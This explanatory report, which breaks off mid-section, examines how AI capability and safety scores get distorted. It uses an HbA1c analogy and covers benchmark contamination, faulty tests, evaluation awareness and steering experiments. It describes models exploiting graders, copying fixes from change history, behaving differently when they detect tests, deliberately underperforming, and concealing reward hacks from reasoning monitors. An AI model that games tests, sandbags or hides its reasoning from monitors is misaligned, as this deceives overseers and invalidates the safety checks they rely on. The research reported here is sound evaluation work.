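Among 1,000 Black men, about 117 would have the variant. The "possible" rule would flag roughly 305 men, including 95 of the 117. A clinic that tested only those 305 would avoid about 70% of the tests but miss 22 men with the variant. The "probable" rule would flag about 14 men, of whom 12 would have the variant, and miss the other 105. That rule could help a doctor decide whom to test first, but treating everyone else as unaffected would be dangerous.

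The method works less well for women. Only about 1.5% of the women had two copies of the variant, so false alarms outnumbered true cases even though the false alarm rate was fairly low. The "possible" rule flagged 76% of the women with two copies, but they made up only 6% of all the women it flagged.

The "possible" rule also became less selective when Pershad and colleagues applied it to 48,031 Black patients with type 2 diabetes whose genetic data they did not have. It flagged 64% of them, all of whom a clinic following the rule would have to test, while the "probable" rule flagged 1%. Glucose varies more in people with diabetes, so a single sample is more likely to be well above the usual value for a given HbA1c.

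Over 20 years, eye damage developed in 13.9% of patients flagged as possibly G6PD deficient and 14.3% of those flagged as probably deficient, compared with 11.2% of patients overall. After adjustment for age, smoking, blood pressure and other factors, the risk was still 35% to 41% higher in the flagged groups. The rule tends to select people whose glucose is high for their HbA1c, and high glucose damages the eyes whatever the reason for the gap, so the higher risk does not confirm that these patients had G6PD deficiency. It does suggest that the flag could help doctors find patients whose HbA1c understates their risk, even when a G6PD test comes back normal.

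A genetic test needs to be done only once, and doctors could then use glucose measurements for anyone with the deficiency. The test cannot show whether women with one copy of the variant are deficient, so they need a test of the enzyme itself. Bentley and colleagues found that the genetic and enzyme tests agreed in all 173 other people who had both. But after a recent loss of red cells, the enzyme test can look normal even in someone with the deficiency, possibly because the remaining cells are young.

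## Which conditions make an AI capability score too high or too low?

Evaluators can list the conditions that distort AI capability scores, as doctors do for HbA1c, and give a mechanism and a usual direction for each. The sizes of these distortions are less certain, because nobody has a second measure of programming ability as dependable as a plasma glucose test. Much of the best evidence concerns programming benchmarks, and one of them, SWE-bench Verified, has some errors that raise scores and others that lower them.

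Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether models could fix real software faults. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a fault or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check that the patch resolves the issue and others to check that it has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

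Many of the original tests rejected correct patches, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely reported scores on it for the next year and a half. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests were still faulty.

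### Contamination

The code and human fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have been trained on the solution before the test. To look for signs of this, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, varying the approach over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identifier.

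Recall of this kind proves that a model has seen the material before, but not that seeing it raised the score. The best clue to the size of the effect is 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter of that name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

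If recall explains all 31 successes, contamination added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score on the 500 problems. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, which would make the effect smaller. But recall may also have helped with ordinary problems, which this count leaves out. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no overall estimate of the effect.

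### Faulty items

Faulty test items usually lower a score. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 problems, a solution could pass the tests only if it was written in one particular way. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so it failed correct patches that used any other name. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

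The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who knew nothing about the hidden tests might therefore score only about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, partly because each one comes from a fix that a project's maintainers had accepted. OpenAI's figure is higher even if all 362 problems outside the audit are sound. The two organisations may disagree about how serious a flaw must be to count. Maintainers who accept a fix have also judged only the code, not whether an outsider could tell from the issue what a fix must do to pass the tests.

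When SWE-bench Verified's tests require a function name that the problem doesn't mention, a competent programmer fails, but a model that remembers the original fix can supply the name and pass. Faulty items and contamination therefore don't simply cancel out. Two equally capable models could differ by up to 16 points on the faulty problems alone if only one remembered the fixes.

Faulty tests are a measurement error that better tests would in principle remove, but better tests have proved difficult to write. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Contamination was rarer there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of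 the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

### Graders that accept incomplete work

Some faults raise scores instead. If the tests cover only part of a requested feature, an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the agent-assisted review found it to be the main fault in 4.1%. These figures are upper limits on the points a model could gain this way, because some patches that pass such tests are complete.

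The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks, not counting those with incomplete tests, have faults that tend to make good patches fail. A model that failed all of those tasks could score no more than about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details from conventions in the surrounding code, which would be a real skill. It may also have remembered or found the original fix.

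Models could sometimes find the fix during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history. Such copying affects the score in the same way as contamination, but evaluators can prevent it by deleting the history, while they cannot remove what a model learned in training.

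In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) mention other cases where leading models exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. They caution that these examples come from particular tasks and set-ups and do not show how common the behaviour is. How much this inflates a score depends on the grader, so a figure from one benchmark is a poor estimate for another.

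### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score without using any test items, by training the model on the same kind of task. A multiple-choice biology exam measures both knowledge of biology and skill at answering multiple-choice questions, and practice in any subject improves that skill. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites research from 2025 in which developers did different amounts of this training, which distorted comparisons between model families. Koyejo does not regard this as cheating. A model that has practised programming tasks is better at them, and its score is too high only as evidence of broader ability.

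The effect can be large when a result depends on few items. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, METR's set contained only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the estimate. Two more successes would raise a model's success rate in that range by 14 percentage points.

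The post adds that most of these tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas where developers were already training their models for commercial reasons. METR's estimate can therefore exceed what the same model could do in other kinds of work, even if no developer trained for METR's test.

### Weak elicitation, small budgets and refusals

A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, budget and other means evaluators use to draw out its abilities. Poor elicitation almost always makes the score too low. The computer that runs the test can also lower the score, because a correct patch may fail if the machine runs out of memory. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found and fixed faults in the software it was using to run SWE-Bench Pro, and checked its set-up by reproducing the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench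 Pro* also documents the hardware.

Whether a model appears able to do a long task can depend on its budget. In November 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

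If AISI had stopped every run at 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would have been about 50% instead of 100%. GPT-6 Astra's would have been lower still, since even a 42-hour limit would have held it to five successes in 11. A model that knew about the limit might have worked differently, so the effect of a deadline could be smaller.

Some published trends depend on a limit on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Long tasks use more tokens than short ones, so a fixed limit probably understates the ability of the strongest models most.

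Refusals can also lower a capability score. Developers use training and filters to make models decline dangerous requests, and a cybersecurity test would normally count a refusal as a failure. AISI therefore tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Without results from both settings, there is no way to tell how much refusals would have lowered the scores. A score lowered by refusals would accurately describe what the public version does for a user who asks directly, but it would understate what the model could do if someone stole it or found a way around the safeguards.

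A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, but that problem matters more for safety scores.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study that examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Saturation was common even among newer benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

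A benchmark can saturate before scores get near 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, scores of 79% and 81% differ by ten problems. GPT-5.2 solved about 30 problems that should have been almost impossible, so a two-point gap could easily come from differences in what the models remember. Chance alone can also produce such a gap, because the standard error of a score near 80% on 500 problems is about 1.8 points. A review of 445 articles on benchmarks, also cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

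Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the success rate cannot show which is better at such attacks. Their times do distinguish them, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median was little more than a third of its predecessor's. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and its success rate does not show whether it came close. A test can therefore be too hard for one model and too easy for the next without giving a result between 0% and 100%.

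When a model passes nearly every task, the few remaining failures largely determine its estimated ability. METR (2026) found this as its own tasks became saturated. In early 2026, it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR has since added much longer tasks. Even so, its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

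The table lists the conditions and the best available estimates of how much each changes the score, in percentage points. Several estimates come from simple calculations on published figures, and each applies only to the benchmark named.

| Modifier | Usual error | Measured or estimated size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | About 6 on SWE-bench Verified | 31 near-impossible problems that one model solved |
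| Tests that reject correct work | Too low | Up to 16 on SWE-bench Verified | Engineers' audit of 138 problems |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Too high | At most 4 to 9 on SWE-Bench Pro | Two reviews of the same tasks |
| Training for the test | Too high for broader claims | No reliable figure | Comparisons between model families |
| Small budget | Too low | About 50 on Zero Energy with a limit of 15.4 hours | Calculated from 12 runs |
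| Refusals | Too low as a measure of ability | Not established | AISI tested only with safeguards off |
| Saturation | Hides differences between models | Affects 29 of 60 benchmarks | Review of widely used benchmarks |

### What happens with new questions?

Contamination occurs when the model is trained, so a score can be misleading even if the evaluator leaves every question unchanged. Distribution shift, in its strict sense, means that new questions come from a different distribution from the old ones, so an unchanged model gets a different score.

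In a classic 2019 experiment, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which a program must identify the main object. Koyejo reports that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but that the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The new photographs were somewhat harder for every program. The old scores were therefore too high as estimates of accuracy on photographs in general, but still useful for choosing the best program.

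Koyejo warns against applying this result too widely. Harder questions affect all models in much the same way, but contamination and training for the test affect some models more than others, so they can change the ranking as well as the scores.

A revision of METR's time horizons is a more recent example of a shift in the questions. When METR changed its pool of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty (METR, 2026). The ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to that of each GPT-4 version grew by a factor of 2.4 for one and 3.6 for the other. The estimated doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. The newer model was still ahead, as in the ImageNet experiment, but the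 size of its lead and the apparent speed of progress depended on which tasks METR had chosen.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

A patch that passes its tests may still be of little use to the software's maintainers. METR (2026) tested this in March by asking four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they normally would. The maintainers assessed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

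Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore received an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The result barely changed when METR counted a patch as accepted if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

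The maintainers' reasons showed both measurement error and interpretation error. Some patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, so the tests should not have passed them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly measured whether those patches worked, and the mistake would be to infer that they were ready to use.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 issues involved. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that tests often reject correct solutions, because the two used different standards. METR counted a test's rejection as mistaken only if a maintainer would have accepted the patch, whereas OpenAI asked only whether the code did what the description required. Maintainers turned down many working patches for poor style.

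The 24-point gap cannot be used as a fixed correction for every score. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise after a review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems, in which case part of the gap comes from weak elicitation. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

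### Do higher scores mean faster work?

Benchmark scores also poorly predicted how much AI tools would help programmers. In early 2025, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. In an experiment from February to June that year, experienced developers chose tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

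METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that these figures underestimate the speedup (METR, 2026).

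Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

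A test of usefulness, like a benchmark, can thus be misleading. The early result was a reasonable estimate for experienced developers using early-2025 tools, but it is weak evidence of how useful today's tools are.

METR tried to avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot, it randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares one AI model with another, so it does not show how much either one helps a person who would otherwise work without AI. It also used only one task, whose result a computer can measure, and AI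 models tend to do best on tasks of that kind.

Even a real gain in coding speed may not lead to much more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. With AI agents, the delay came from code review. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This matches the maintainers' complaints in METR's study. If checking is the slowest step in a firm, a model that writes twice as much code will mainly increase the amount of code waiting for review.

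### Open-ended research

The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work may be wider in research, where no automatic test can decide whether an answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The findings were not yet public, so the agent could not have inflated its result by seeing them in training or looking them up.

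The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and free access to the web. It did all the engineering without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. In both runs the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. It sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none was accepted. It mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats.

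Kirgis and colleagues note that the authors who reviewed the agent's papers knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. But both reviewers knew the question well and were confident in their verdicts. Ordinary peer review also has serious faults. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, one would have rejected about half of those the other accepted.

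It is harder to decide whether the agent lacked ability or suitable elicitation. It stopped after spending less than half of its model-usage budget, even though its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. A better set-up might have kept it working. But judging when a problem is solved well enough is part of research, so anyone who supplies that judgement is doing some of the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the failures recurred, which makes a fault in one particular set-up a less likely explanation.

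Two papers are a small sample, and the models are no longer the strongest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in every run that finished, so a failure by the older model is weak evidence about newer ones. But METR's November update suggests that a gap remained. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

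### Reading a perfect score

The Zero Energy result shows how much a score can depend on test conditions. AISI spent five months building the network with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI stresses that Zero Energy had no such weakness and had stronger security controls.

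But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that an error in the set-up gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards and tested a pre-release version.

How much each condition matters depends on the claim the score is used to support. All these conditions make the score too high as evidence that any user of the public model could break into a well-run company. A real user would face the safeguards and would have to gain the extra access unaided. A real security team would also have had a median of more than 15 hours to notice the attack. AISI has described its networks in general as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert, so a model in such a test can attack conspicuously without lowering its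 score.

If the question is instead what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards, switching them off was right, because leaving them on would have made the score too low. The absence of defenders and the head start would still be problems. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" on the company's own cyber risk scale.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the success rate itself. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and also faced no defenders, those conditions alone cannot explain why it failed every time and its successors did not. Active defenders might have stopped all three models, and AISI could then have missed the improvement. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, without waiting for a test with defenders.

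## Which conditions make an AI safety score misleading?

A safety score estimates how a model will usually behave, but the evaluator can observe only a sample of the situations the model will meet after release. One safe answer therefore proves much less than one demonstration of an ability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, for example, which proves that it has that ability even if it later fails.

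Such a sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test conversations, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 0.3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 bad ones. The limit also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, but many models can distinguish between them.

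### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in what the model writes, its answers to direct questions and its internal activity.

Most published figures for test awareness count written remarks. A second language model, acting as a judge, reads the reasoning that the tested model writes before its answer and flags any mention of a test. The count can fall by about half if the judge reads only summaries of that reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but in only 2.6% of the summaries. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt looked like manipulation, appeared in 53% of the raw texts and 29% of the summaries.

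Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked this of 37 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training to follow instructions improved detection more than model size did.

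Much of this skill came from recognizing exam-style formatting. When the researchers used prompts whose format and purpose varied independently, the best result fell to 0.622. One version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance, because it classified nearly every benchmark-format prompt as a test. Another drawback of a direct question is that it puts the idea of a test into the prompt.

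Internal signals avoid the need for the model to write anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took from earlier work 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt and averaged the differences:

v = (1/16) × Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

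Here xᵢ⁺ is the prompt that mentions a real user, xᵢ⁻ is the matching prompt that mentions an evaluator, and a is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The direction v can then serve as a probe, because projecting the activity for any new prompt onto v gives a score that is lower when the activity looks more test-like.

In all six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the internal score separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an area under the curve above 0.7 at the best layer. The judge found no written sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The correlation between the internal score and the written signs stayed below 0.19 in every model, and for most models a random direction did just as well. A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it has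 not detected a test. But the internal score may partly reflect formatting, because benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity, and another learns to reconstruct it from the description. A description earns a high reward if the reconstruction is accurate. During safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned tests in cases where the model's own writing did not.

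jeibros reports in *claude knows when youre testing it* that such unstated awareness of being tested appeared in 16% to 26% of safety tests but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found less of it after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Both results would be expected if the method works. But nobody can check the method's descriptions against what the model represents, and some include details that are plainly false.

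### Why published rates differ so much

Reported awareness of being tested seems to be rising. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits that it might be in a test, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. The post adds that Claude Mythos Preview has behaved as if it recognised a test without mentioning one in its reasoning.

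The same model can show very different rates of test awareness in different tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on an awareness measure when Neo Research placed it in fictional scenarios that threatened its goals or continued operation. Results in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) imply a rate below 14% for the same model on more ordinary tasks. Qwen3-32B's rate varied just as much between Heidari and colleagues' tests and those in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026), which deliberately used prompts that made the model suspicious.

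| Model | Test | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behavioural audits | 10% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A bet involving a donation | 5.1% of raw reasoning |
| Kimi K2.6 | Threats to the model's goals or operation | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Tasks with hints about preferences | Under 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful requests chosen to raise suspicion | About 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty benchmark | 5.3% |

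Different judges produced these rates using different rules, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. It does suggest that an awareness rate reflects the test at least as much as the model.

Further training can change the rate too. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes two versions of an open model that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for correct answers. That version stated awareness of being tested roughly twice as often as the other. The post also cites research in which the company Goodfire and AISI concluded that stated awareness inflates measured safety. If so, a safety score could improve between two versions partly because the newer one recognises more tests.

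Heidari and colleagues examined models from the same family and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use existed before any fine-tuning. The distinction became clearer in the first stage of fine-tuning and hardly changed after that. Later training may therefore affect how often a model mentions a test more than how well it detects one.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

The most direct experiments change a model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it writes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes internal features that grew stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed that feature, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

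According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, suppressing one direction in a related experiment lowered the model's stated awareness of being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If these figures are right, the original 0% rate depended partly on the model recognising the test.

Steering is imprecise, however, and can damage a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication in which unrelated directions worked as well as the ones meant to suppress awareness. Some of the extra misbehaviour could therefore come from general disruption.

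If a model's awareness of being tested rises as its safety score improves, the improvement may not be real. Longterm Wiki reports that in an experiment with OpenAI's o3, training against scheming cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Even if every additional case of awareness prevented a covert action, that would account for only 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points. The rest must come from a real change in behaviour or from awareness that the measure missed, and the figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

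Zhuang and Aranguri gave 55 disguised harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and sorted the answers by what the model wrote about the user's purpose. It refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, so if test awareness caused the whole difference from the 34.7% rate, it inflated the score by ten percentage points.

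Suspicion of a safety test probably did not cause the whole gap in refusals. Some requests are more obviously harmful than others, and these may provoke both suspicion and refusal. When every request counts equally, the gap between safety suspicion and no suspicion shrinks from 45 points to 35. A model that is already likely to refuse may also be more likely to mention a test. The researchers tried to settle this by inserting sentences about testing into reasoning that had contained none. The choice of sentence changed the result by up to 21.9 points, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so the experiment shows only that the wording matters.

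Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests but varied what the models were told about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The drop after mentioning a grader would worry an evaluator because it makes models look safer in a test. But since compliance fell even further when the situation was described as real, any reminder of consequences may make these models more careful, whether or not they believe they are in a test.

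A model that senses that nothing is real may instead behave less safely, which makes its safety score too low. Compliance by one small model, Qwen2-7B, rose by 30 points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* similarly found that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences appear absent. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

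Keyword scoring also hid almost all of the effect of framing. When Nayan and colleagues searched the answers for keywords, compliance seemed to fall by only about half a point under either description. When a language model judged the same answers, it fell by about five points under one description and six under the other.

### Can a model recognise a test and behave normally?

A model could note that a prompt looks artificial and still answer as it would have otherwise. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* offers some support for this. It compared what 15 models wrote in their reasoning when a hint about preferences came from the user and when it came from a tool. In 11 of the models, fewer than 5% of cases in each condition were flagged as showing such awareness. Excluding the flagged cases did not remove the difference between the two sources, and the difference grew slightly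 in the three models that the exclusion affected most.

This makes awareness a less likely explanation for that particular result. It is less reassuring about safety tests, because the study did not measure dangerous behaviour and could exclude only the cases its judge had flagged.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show how much such a filter can miss. They used models trained to write a harmless kind of code annotation more often in tests than in real use, and rewrote the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the annotations 7 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Removing every stated suspicion can therefore leave the difference in behaviour intact, though the experiment does not show how common such a difference is, because the models were deliberately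 trained to have it.

Awareness of being tested clearly changes some models' behaviour under some conditions, by a few points to several tens of points. The effect on any particular score is usually unknown. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs referred to testing so often. The evaluator treated the result as uninterpretable, much as a laboratory declines to report HbA1c for a patient with two variant haemoglobin genes.

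A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also underperform on purpose, and the low score would then make it look safer than it is. More computation or better prompts may not correct this error, because the model already has the ability and is withholding it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

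### When training changes only the visible sign

Evaluators often judge a model by its written reasoning, which works only while that reasoning reflects what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that weakened this link. A training run penalized reward hacking, which means earning marks by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

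Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring the text. But features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

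Suppose hacks became more common at the same rate as their telltale features. If the model produced 100 hacks in some period at the start of training, it would have mentioned 89 of them. In a period of the same length at the end, it would have produced 126 hacks and mentioned only 80, so the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The accident happened in a small run that was not part of any released model, so it is not evidence that Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

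A measure of evaluation awareness that relies on what a model says could be misleading if the developer trained the model to stop mentioning tests. The score would fall whether or not the model still recognised tests. Similarly, drugs such as dapsone lower HbA1c without changing blood glucose.

### Does a test of one agent predict a team's behaviour?

Developers usually test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run teams of AI agents that build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads in such teams, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could pass this test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report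 the fault.

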